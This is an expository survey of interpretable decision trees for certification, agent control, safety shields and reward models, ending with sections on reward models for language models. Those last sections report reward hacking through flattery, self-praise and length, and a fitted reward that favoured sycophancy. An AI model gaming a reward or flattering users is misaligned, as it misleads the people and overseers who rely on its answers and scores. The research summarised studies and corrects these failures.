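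The proof also has to match the software that runs. Suppose a program stores a reading of 0.1 in 32 bits and compares it with a threshold of 0.1 stored in 64 bits. The test "reading ≤ 0.1" fails, because the shorter format rounds 0.1 up by a larger amount. VoTE avoids this by using the same number format as the libraries whose models it checks. Compilation can introduce errors too. In aviation, a proof about source code counts for the compiled program only if the compilation process has its own certification (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*). A single tree is fairly easy to reproduce exactly, since it only compares numbers. An ensemble or a network also adds numbers, and the order of addition can slightly change its output.

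### Tracing code to requirements in aviation

Aviation has unusually explicit rules for approving software. Its main software standard, DO-178C, sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. At the more critical levels, developers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also have to trace the code back to the requirements, which helps ensure that no code is there without a reason, and measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercise.

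Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* why neural networks fit these rules badly. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Testers can measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but the result is almost meaningless, because a typical network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input and its behaviour depends on the weights. In one case they cite, a single random input exercised all of the code.

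A small tree fits much better. Written as nested if-statements, the robot's tree has three tests and four outcomes. Four inputs are enough to reach every leaf, for example (d = 1, v = 1), (d = 3, v = 1), (d = 3, v = 2) and (d = 6, v = 2). Engineers can trace "if d ≤ 2, stop" to a requirement about minimum distance. A learned threshold is harder to justify. If CART chose 1.97 instead of 2, the only basis for that number would be the training data, and someone would have to justify or replace it, which is manageable with three thresholds.

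DO-178C also lets developers keep parameters in a separate file if they verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for large networks. The thresholds of a small tree could plausibly qualify. A supplement called DO-333 also allows formal proofs as part of the process. Urban and Miné report that aircraft developers already use a program called Astrée to prove that software with up to a few million lines of code is free of certain run-time errors.

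A tree has much less of an advantage in showing that its training data are adequate. Durand and colleagues want developers to list all the conditions in which a system will operate, with their expected proportions, and to show that the test data represent them. They also want developers to include rare cases and keep the final test data away from the people who build the model. A tree trained only on data from dry floors would fail this requirement, and so would a network trained on the same data. A reader could see that the tree never tests whether the floor is wet, but couldn't tell from the tree that every record came from a dry day.

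Durand and colleagues argue against restricting aircraft to interpretable models, because using weaker models would mean losing some of the safety gains that machine learning offers. They would judge a model by its measured failure rate and use conventional software to monitor and limit its outputs. Their argument is strong for using a network to find the runway in a camera image, since interpretable models do badly on raw images, but weaker for decisions that depend on a few meaningful numbers, where an interpretable model may perform just as well.

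The benefit of using a tree also depends on how serious a failure would be. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that even a neural network can meet the existing objectives at Level D, where failures have minor effects, because the requirement to trace the detailed design applies only at Levels A to C. A small tree would have more of an advantage at those levels. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) places decision trees and random forests in the same middle category of complexity, between linear models and neural networks. That grouping ignores a large difference, since a program can check a single tree in linear time but may be unable to check a forest at all.

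### Where the aviation rules stand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act and a basis for wider use of AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology, which suggests that a tree would not be exempt because it is readable. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) outlines the first proposal and a proposed third issue of its technical guidance in a paper for a September meeting of aviation regulators.

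Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, are developing a separate standard, ED-324, for machine learning in aircraft. It was still an unpublished draft when Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA described it in September 2025. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) reports that both the draft and EASA's guidance covered only functions whose failure would have minor or major effects. In aviation, "major" ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so neither document covered learned models in the most critical functions.

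A team that wanted to use a tree in such a function could treat the learned tree as a first draft. Engineers would justify every rule and threshold as a requirement, write the code from those requirements, and submit it as ordinary software under DO-178C. Regulators might still ask where the rules came from, and the team would have to justify a threshold of 1.97, for example, by more than its fit to the data.

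## Can a tree control an agent or limit its actions?

A robot makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. A decision tree can select all of the robot's actions, or a neural network can select them while the tree only blocks the dangerous ones.

An agent, such as a robot or program, often learns to act through reinforcement learning. At each step it observes its state (its current situation), takes an action and receives a reward, such as 1 for a delivered box and −1,000 for a collision. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the function that maps states to actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. The value V(s) is the expected total future reward from state s under that policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a first and then follows its policy. Neural networks suit this kind of training because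 a small change to a weight changes the output slightly, whereas a small change to a tree's threshold usually leaves the output the same and occasionally switches it to a different action.

### Copying a network with VIPER

One solution is to train a network first and then fit a tree to its behaviour. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, presented a method for this called VIPER:

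1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it visits. In the first round this policy is the network, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Give each state a weight, and draw a new sample in which states with higher weights appear more often.
5. Fit a tree to the sample with CART.
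6. Repeat from step 1, and finally keep the tree that performs best in tests.

Running the tree matters because its mistakes take it to states that the network never visits. If a tree learned only from the network's own runs, it would have no examples of how to recover after turning too close to a shelf. An older method called DAGGER already did this, and VIPER added the weights:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

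The weight is the reward that the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action. Suppose a person is just ahead of the warehouse robot. Stopping has an expected future reward of 50 and proceeding has one of −950, so the weight is 1,000. In an empty aisle, proceeding has an expected reward of 50 and stopping has one of 48, so the weight is 2. The first state will appear 500 times as often in the sample, so CART will give more priority to classifying it correctly. For networks that output only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities as Q-values.

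Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show that simply counting a copied policy's disagreements with the network is a misleading way to judge it, because a policy with high fidelity can still fail. The largest reward lies through a side exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the exit, so it misses the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right earns nearly the maximum, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere.

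| Task | Tree size | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (a ball, a paddle and walls) | 31 nodes | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |

None of these trees worked from raw pixels. The Atari Pong network took the screen image as input, but its tree received a few numbers for the position and motion of the ball and paddle. Only the two smallest trees are easy to read. The Pong tree has 385 leaves, although a tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21.

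DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to reach a perfect score on Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues later found no such advantage for VIPER on the same game (*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They suggest that the results may differ because they used another kind of split, or because they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth.

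*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to teams of agents. Its program grows all the agents' trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do. With trees at most six levels deep, the agents coordinated better in three simulated environments than agents whose trees were fitted separately.

### Proofs about Pong and cart-pole

A program can easily check which action a tree gives in any region of inputs. To prove that a sequence of actions is safe, it also needs a model of how the environment responds to each action. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove that their tree always wins. Instead, they checked how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action, at five random states. Each check took under three seconds. For a neural network, a verifier called Reluplex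 took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

The researchers wrote the model of toy Pong's dynamics themselves. In it, the ball moves in straight lines, bounces without losing speed, and always has at least a minimum vertical speed. They set out to prove that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen is always on its way back up within 40 steps. If this holds for every such ball, it holds again after each bounce, so the tree never loses, however long the game lasts.

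The first attempt failed because the verifier found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games without revealing this fault. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One added a split at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region, and the other made the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the verifier proved in about five seconds that the tree never loses.

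The proof for cart-pole is much weaker. It shows that the pole stays up for the first ten steps if the cart and pole start almost at rest and their motion follows a linear approximation. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, which means that the system returns to its target after a small disturbance. The tree and the network it copied both earned perfect rewards, but neither was stable, because the reward required only that the pole not fall. The researchers therefore fitted another three-node tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, to a conventional controller and proved that this tree was stable near upright. That proof also relies on an approximation of the motion.

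### Searching for the best small tree

A small tree may be unable to copy a complicated network, even if another small tree would do the task well. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) therefore search directly for the tree that earns the most reward, rather than imitating a network. Their program, OMDT, takes a complete description of the task, including the probability of every outcome of every action, and treats the choice of splits, thresholds and actions as one optimisation problem. As the solver runs, it finds better trees and lowers an upper limit on the reward that any tree of that size could earn. When the best tree's reward equals that limit, no tree of that size can do better.

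Vos and Verwer tested trees with at most seven splits and eight leaves on 13 small problems. All the inputs were ready-made quantities, such as coordinates on a grid. In eight of the problems, OMDT's trees did about as well as the best policy of any size, and in seven the solver proved within two hours that no better tree existed within the size limit. The table shows some of the results, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1.

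| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in three dimensions | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Exclusive-or | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

On the frozen lake, an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The best policy often takes the agent through the right side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy what that policy does there. But an agent following VIPER's tree never reached that side, and the tree had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT used leaves only for the parts of the lake that an agent following its tree would reach.

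Noughts and crosses, with only 2,424 states, was already too large for OMDT to beat VIPER in two hours. OMDT also needs the full list of probabilities, which nobody has for a busy warehouse, whereas VIPER can learn from a simulator.

### Trees that people can edit

Kohler and colleagues' program, INTERPRETER, also copies a network, but turns the resulting tree into a short Python program. The tree's splits can test the difference between two features, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. They did not match it on Tennis, and they failed to control two simulated walking robots. For the Atari games, the inputs were object coordinates that a separate program read from the game's memory. These coordinates can leave out things the agent needs, such as the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man.

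Reading the program for Pong revealed a fault that did not show in its score. One of its six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball. The two almost always moved together in training, so the program played well, but it would do badly against an opponent that stood still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced the paddle variable with the ball variable in that test, and the program then played well against both kinds of opponent without retraining.

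In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game rewards the agent for shooting enemies. Researchers added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when a diver's coordinate is above zero. The share of games in which it rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The same change would be much harder to make in a neural network, because no single weight represents "go up when you have a diver".

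Another approach trains the tree by reinforcement learning. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) uses trees that output a plan for the next ten steps. Each split tests one feature, but during training the splits are soft, like those in Frosst and Hinton's trees. In one version, the agent carries out only the first step of the plan, and a person can read the rest as a prediction of what it will do. The best trees began as copies of a network and then trained further without it. The table compares the version that carries out only the first step with small networks that also output ten-step plans.

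| Task | Tree's reward | Network's reward | Parameters in tree | Parameters in network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 195.5 | 193.3 | 278 | 650 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 110 | 522 |
| Lunar lander | 294.3 | 294.6 | 374 | 756 |
| Lunar lander with wind and noise | 246.2 | 273.2 | 573 | 756 |

The inputs were again quantities such as position, angle and speed, not pixels. The pendulum tree has only two leaves, but each leaf contains a weighted sum for each of the ten steps.

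The plans gave a useful but unreliable warning of crashes. For the noisy lunar lander, Hirota and colleagues used a model of its motion to simulate where each plan would lead. In 65 of 96 runs, the simulation correctly predicted whether the lander would crash. It caught 15 of the 17 crashes but also gave 29 false alarms.

A tree that is too large can sometimes be pruned. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, try a series of simplifications and rerun the policy after each one to see how much reward it loses. This measures the controller's performance more directly than counting how often the smaller tree agrees with the larger one.

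### A tree that runs a simulated power grid

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) tested a tree on a more practical task. When a power line carries too much current, operators can redirect the flow by changing how equipment connects at a substation. The researchers trained a neural network to do this on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. They then fitted a tree and a random forest to the neural network's actions in states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The inputs were ready-made measurements, such as the load on each line and the existing connections.

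| | Tree | Random forest | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 199 | 190,628 | not applicable |
| Same action as the network | 78.3% | 63.3% | not applicable |
| Action among the network's top three | 99.9% | 93.8% | not applicable |
| Mean reward | 5,584 | 5,581 | 4,530 |
| Three-week runs completed, out of 100 | 59 | 59 | 37 |

The tree did better than the network it copied, and the forest did no better than the tree despite having 190,000 more nodes. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and still chose some actions at random, while the tree always took the action it had learned as most likely. The task may also need only a simple policy, since one leaf, which always reconfigures the same substation, covered 89.6% of the training examples. A better-trained network might beat the tree, so the result doesn't show that trees are generally better at running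 grids.

The network's choices depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree mostly tested which equipment was connected where. Operators may find such tests natural, but the same connections can be safe under one load and dangerous under another.

In one test scenario, the tree completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so the run counted as a success. Dmitruka and Freivalds call the tree a candidate controller rather than a certified one, and conclude that a real system would need extra safeguards, including hard limits on actions, checks on the effects of equipment failures, and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar situations.

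### How a shield works

A shield is a safeguard that blocks actions that are unsafe according to a model of the environment and leaves every other choice to the agent. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced shields for agents that learn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. Either kind can also protect the agent during training, when it tries many bad actions.

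Blocking only the actions that cause an immediate collision would be too late, because a fast robot can't stop at once. Suppose the warehouse robot is heading towards a person who stands still. Each second it speeds up by 1 metre per second, keeps its speed or slows by 1, and then moves at the new speed for one second. A program can compute the shield as follows:

1. Mark every state in which the robot has hit the person.
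2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow the actions that can't lead to a marked state.

When the robot is 1 metre from the person at a speed of 2, it will hit them even if it brakes, so step 2 marks this state. At 3 metres and a speed of 3, braking leads to that state, so the next round marks this one too. At 4 metres and a speed of 3, the robot can still stop in time by braking every second. The shield therefore allows braking there but blocks keeping the same speed, which would leave the robot 1 metre away at a speed of 3 and unable to avoid hitting the person.

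If outcomes are uncertain, a rule that forbids every possible accident may forbid nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead block actions whose risk is too high. The risk of an action over the next h steps is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The risk of s′ is the chance of an accident if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. For example, if an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state with a risk of 0.5, and otherwise leads to states with no risk, its own risk is 0.05. A shield with a limit of 0.03 would block it.

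### Why one tree for a shield grows too large

Programs usually store a shield as a table of the allowed actions for every state. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a table is almost as hard to understand as the network it restrains. A tree is smaller, but often still too large to read, because a shield has to give every safe action, not just one.

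At a speed of 3, the robot's shield allows only braking at distances of 4 to 6 metres. From 7 to 10 metres it also allows the robot to keep its speed, and from 11 metres it allows all three actions. A tree that controlled the robot could brake at any distance up to 10 metres, which takes one split. The shield's tree has to represent every boundary, and the boundaries change with the speed. With five actions, a leaf may have to hold any of 31 combinations of allowed actions.

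Rieder and colleagues divide the explanation among several trees. A Level 1 tree sorts states into four categories:

- Safe: every action is allowed.
- Critical: some actions are allowed and others are too risky.
- Dangerous: every action is too risky, but no accident has happened yet.
- Unsafe: the agent has already broken the safety rule.

A small Level 2 tree then shows which actions the shield allows in the current state. It covers only the states in one leaf of the Level 1 tree. In a dangerous state, it shows which action carries the least risk, since the shield has to allow at least one. If a person wants to know why the shield blocks a particular action, the program produces a Level 3 tree, which is a diagram of what could happen next rather than a decision tree.

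In one example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The Level 1 tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The Level 2 tree allows only braking because the distance is under 5 metres. The Level 3 tree shows that keeping the same speed would take the vehicle to position 5, where even braking would end in a collision.

The table gives sizes for simulated driving on a motorway and for steering an aircraft along a taxiway. Tree sizes are numbers of nodes.

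| Task | Entries in shield's table | One tree | Level 1 tree | Average Level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

For three lanes and variable speed, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table it replaces. With two levels, a person reads about 100 nodes for a given situation instead of 555. (An appendix gives slightly different sizes for this task, just under 70 nodes at Level 1 and an average of 36 at Level 2.) Some trees are larger than average. With two lanes and variable speed, one Level 2 tree has 81 nodes.

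Part of the simplicity comes from features that the researchers designed by hand, such as the distance that would remain if the car braked now. The Level 1 tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so it doesn't have the errors of an approximate post-hoc explanation. But Rieder and colleagues use the size of the trees as a stand-in for how well people understand them, which they have not yet tested.

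### Acting, forbidding and the model of the environment

A tree that controls an agent has to contain all the skill the task requires. The half-cheetah's tree needed nearly 10,000 nodes to run almost as well as its network. A tree used as a shield only forbids unsafe actions, so it has to describe where the danger begins but can leave the skill to a network of any size. This makes a shield more practical for complicated tasks, but leaves more of the agent's behavior unexplained. People can read why the robot may not speed up, but not why it chose one aisle over another. A shield also doesn't ensure that the job is done correctly, since a robot could carry every box to the wrong shelf without breaking a safety rule.

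The two kinds of tree also need a model of the environment at different times. VIPER can produce a working tree from a network and a simulator, and needs the environment's equations only if someone wants a proof. A shield needs a model from the start, because the model determines which actions it blocks, but its guarantee holds whatever the network does, even if engineers retrain or replace the network. A tree that acts can also run behind a shield, which would meet part of Dmitruka and Freivalds's demand for safeguards.

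Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment might do, but it doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the robot's model assumes a dry floor, but the floor is wet and braking has no effect for the first second. At 4 metres and a speed of 3, the shield allows only braking, as before, but the robot slides to 1 metre from the person, still at a speed of 3, and can no longer stop in time. It hits the person even though the shield did exactly what its designers had proved, because the proof relied on the model's dry floor.

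Software can introduce further gaps. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that computes shields for systems with complicated motion and converts them into smaller trees that allow exactly the same actions. The program divides the possible states into a grid of cells and runs simulations from sample points in each cell to see where an action can lead. These simulations can miss rare outcomes, so the shield and the tree made from it may allow an action that they should block.

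The program also lets designers save computation by leaving variables out of the grid, and it fixes each omitted variable at its starting value. This is harmless for a variable that has no effect on safety, such as a running total of costs. But if designers left out the weight of the robot's load and the robot started empty, the shield would use the braking distance of an empty robot. Someone reading the resulting tree might notice that it never tests the load, but the omission would be much harder to see in a table with 200,000 entries.

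Adding more possible events to the model makes the shield safer but more restrictive. If people can walk towards the robot, it has to brake earlier. If someone might step out from behind any shelf, the robot may have to move slowly along every aisle. Designers can allow a small risk instead, as Jansen and colleagues do, but then they need realistic probabilities for how people behave, which are harder to obtain than a robot's braking distance.

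## Can trees and rules help to train, monitor and test language models?

A small decision tree can control a simple robot but can't write good prose, so it can't replace a language model. It can still help to score a language model's answers during training, or to detect misuse afterwards. Researchers can also train a language model to follow a known tree, then check whether their tools for studying neural networks can find it. The work on scoring began with simulated vehicles and video games.

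### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and people find it hard to write one that covers everything they care about. They find it easier to watch two runs of an agent and choose the better one. A program can then fit a reward model, which scores behaviour, to these choices. Most programs assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(G(B) − G(A))),

where G is the total reward of a run. If two runs have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the better run's chance to 88%. The program adjusts the rewards to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

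The reward model is usually a neural network, so nobody can read which behaviour it favours. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, used a tree instead. Each leaf covers a box of situations and holds one reward, and a run collects the reward of whichever leaf it is in at each step. Their program builds the tree as follows:

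1. Ask people to compare pairs of runs.
2. Give each run a score that fits the comparisons.
3. Divide each run's score evenly among its steps.
4. Set each leaf's reward to the average value of the steps that fall in it.
5. Split the leaves further, then prune the tree with a penalty for each leaf.

Suppose two runs of the warehouse robot last ten steps each, and the comparisons give the first run a score of 10 and the second a score of 0. Each step is then worth 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. If the first run spends two steps within 2 metres of a person and the second spends eight, the leaf "d ≤ 2" gets a reward of 0.2 and the leaf "d > 2" gets 0.8.

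Dividing the score evenly is crude, because a run that goes well until a crash gets a low value for every step, including the good ones. Errors like this partly cancel out over many runs, but if some irrelevant behaviour nearly always occurs in good runs, the tree will reward that behaviour too.

The original program chose splits that made the values within each leaf as similar as possible, as CART does for numerical answers. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, instead chose the split that most reduced the number of comparisons the tree got wrong. They tested both kinds of tree on three simulated aircraft tasks. A program, rather than a person, made 1,000 comparisons using a reward the researchers had written. Because they knew this true reward, they could measure how much performance an agent lost by using each reward model instead. In the table, 0 means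 the agent did as well as one with direct access to the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than random.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, split by comparison errors | Tree, split by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase another aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for a person to read. The better kind of tree lost a little performance on two tasks and more on formation flying, where the true reward was a simple weighted sum. As with braking distances, a tree needs many splits to represent effects that add up.

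### What the reward trees revealed

Bewley and Lecue collected comparisons from 62 people for four tasks. Agents trained on the resulting trees learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum, but not to finish a maze or drive a car to a goal.

The car's tree showed what had gone wrong. It correctly gave the highest reward for being very close to the goal. But it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor along the car's starting direction, and inside the corridor it could reward facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so it reached the goal most easily when the goal was straight ahead. Most successful runs therefore stayed in the corridor, and the tree rewarded staying there. One agent trained on this tree drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it. Researchers call this kind of error causal confusion.

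In another test, one person compared runs while the agent was still learning to land the spacecraft. The program stopped updating the reward after 100 runs. At that point the tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the person had time to react to the fast landings. The new tree penalised descending too quickly, and the agent landed more gently.

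Bewley and colleagues examined a 17-leaf tree for the chase task. The true reward heavily penalised flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree had learned this threshold. It had not learned that the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, since the smallest distance in any of its splits was 43.3. The researchers could also trace the low reward for flying too low to the comparisons that supported it. The leaf that assigned this reward contained 30 steps from four runs. In all 49 comparisons between a run that entered this leaf and one that entered the neighbouring leaf instead, the second run won. Tracing a neural network's score back to particular comparisons is much harder.

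### Reward trees with soft splits

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) uses soft trees like Frosst and Hinton's. These trees can learn directly from comparisons and take images as input.

In the paper's version of the cart-pole task, the true reward required the pole to stay nearly upright and the cart to stay on a section of track. The tree was trained on comparisons between runs of an agent that moved at random, and in these runs the pole usually fell long before the cart left the track. The tree had three splits, which depended mostly on the pole's angle, and none marked the ends of the track. An agent trained on this tree still scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position. When it started at the edge of the track, it scored about 8, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 172.

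Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment" because ordinary tests don't reveal it. A neural reward model had the same fault, and the agent trained on it scored about 21 from the edge. With the tree, the researchers could find the fault before they trained any agent.

They also built grids in which each square showed a handwritten digit whose value was the reward. The table gives the share of the best possible reward that agents collected.

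| Digits | Tree, using one leaf | Tree, averaging all leaves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 95.3% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| 0 to 9 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.7% |

The tree for four digits had three splits, and pictures of its filters showed recognisable strokes. The tree for ten digits had four levels and was hard to interpret. As with other soft trees, averaging all the leaves worked better but was harder to explain.

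The trees did worse on two Atari games. In Beam Rider, one tree gave no reward for images in which the player had just destroyed an enemy ship. The screen flashes yellow both when this happens and when the player loses a life, and the tree appeared to have confused the two. Agents trained on the trees moved to the side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a neural reward model did the same, although they scored better on average. The researchers had to interpret each split by looking at the images it sent most strongly to the left or right, which is far less certain than reading a rule such as "d ≤ 2".

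### From games to text

Developers train language models with similar comparisons. People, or another model, choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A tree can't usefully take raw text as input, so in newer designs a neural network scores each answer on several named qualities, and a simpler rule combines the scores.

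Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. For example, safety can count for more when a request is dangerous and for less when it is a maths problem. Most of the scores tended to rise with verbosity, so before adding the scores, the program subtracts from each the multiple of the verbosity score that removes its correlation with verbosity.

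The model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on. Readers can see how much each quality counted towards an answer's score, but not why, because another neural network sets the weights.

Li (2025) used a decision tree to combine the scores. Its features are the differences between two answers in helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The tree makes at most three tests, then gives the probability that the first answer is better.

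Li first used such trees, with ratings from people rather than a network, to study how people and language models choose between answers. The trees for people and for GPT-4o both started with helpfulness, followed by correctness and coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, started with verbosity. This finding is useful to anyone who plans to use that model as a judge.

In the reward model, a network with 27 billion parameters estimates the five ratings. The reward model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, compared with 94.3 for the model it was built on. The tree may not account for the gain, since Li also used additional ratings and preferences in training. The tree's first test also explains little, because checking which answer the network rates as more helpful overall is almost the same as checking which answer is better.

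### A constitution as a weighted sum

The most detailed readable reward is not a tree. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which describes how Claude should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Their experiments used the 89 criteria that varied enough to matter or that the researchers wanted to adjust. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

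reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉.

A program sets the initial weights by fitting this sum to a language model's rankings of answers, which the model makes with guidance from the constitution. Developers can then change any weight by hand. The researchers trained three models of 12 to 20 billion parameters with this reward. For each model, they generated several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to imitate the answers they kept.

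For one of the models, Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. If two reviews of a poem differ only in their sycophancy scores, 2 and 0, a weight of 0.5 gives the flattering review one more point, so training would favour it. Changing the weight to −0.5 reverses this.

A judge can't reliably detect sycophancy from a single answer, since the model might have praised the poem anyway. The program therefore compares the answer with new ones that the model gives when the prompt omits the user's opinion. To measure the effect of a penalty, Gaebler and colleagues asked the trained models to rate the same text after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings. It also reduced the difference for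 arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

Other weights also had predictable effects. Increasing the reward for conservative arguments and reducing it for liberal ones made answers more conservative, including on topics left out of training, and had little effect on how harmful the answers were. Increasing the reward for helpfulness made answers more helpful but more harmful. Someone can adjust this trade-off by changing the weights, but still has to decide where to set them.

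The criteria also limited what the reward could learn from biased data. The researchers altered a growing share of preferences to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Neural reward models passed this bias on to the models they trained, while the weighted sum passed on very little. One criterion records whether an answer treats people differently by gender, but none records which gender it favours, so no weight could directly reward stereotypes.

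### Is a readable reward harder to exploit?

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to get a high score without doing what the score should measure. Readable rewards are still vulnerable to it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length as common examples when a language model does the scoring.

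The experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separate two causes of reward hacking. One is a judge that wrongly marks a criterion as met, for example by giving full credit when an answer meets only part of it. In medicine and science, training with weak judges produced large gains in reward that stronger judges didn't confirm. The other cause is a missing criterion. Even strong judges using the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without the list preferred the original model. Better judges therefore reduced reward hacking but couldn't make up for criteria missing from the list.

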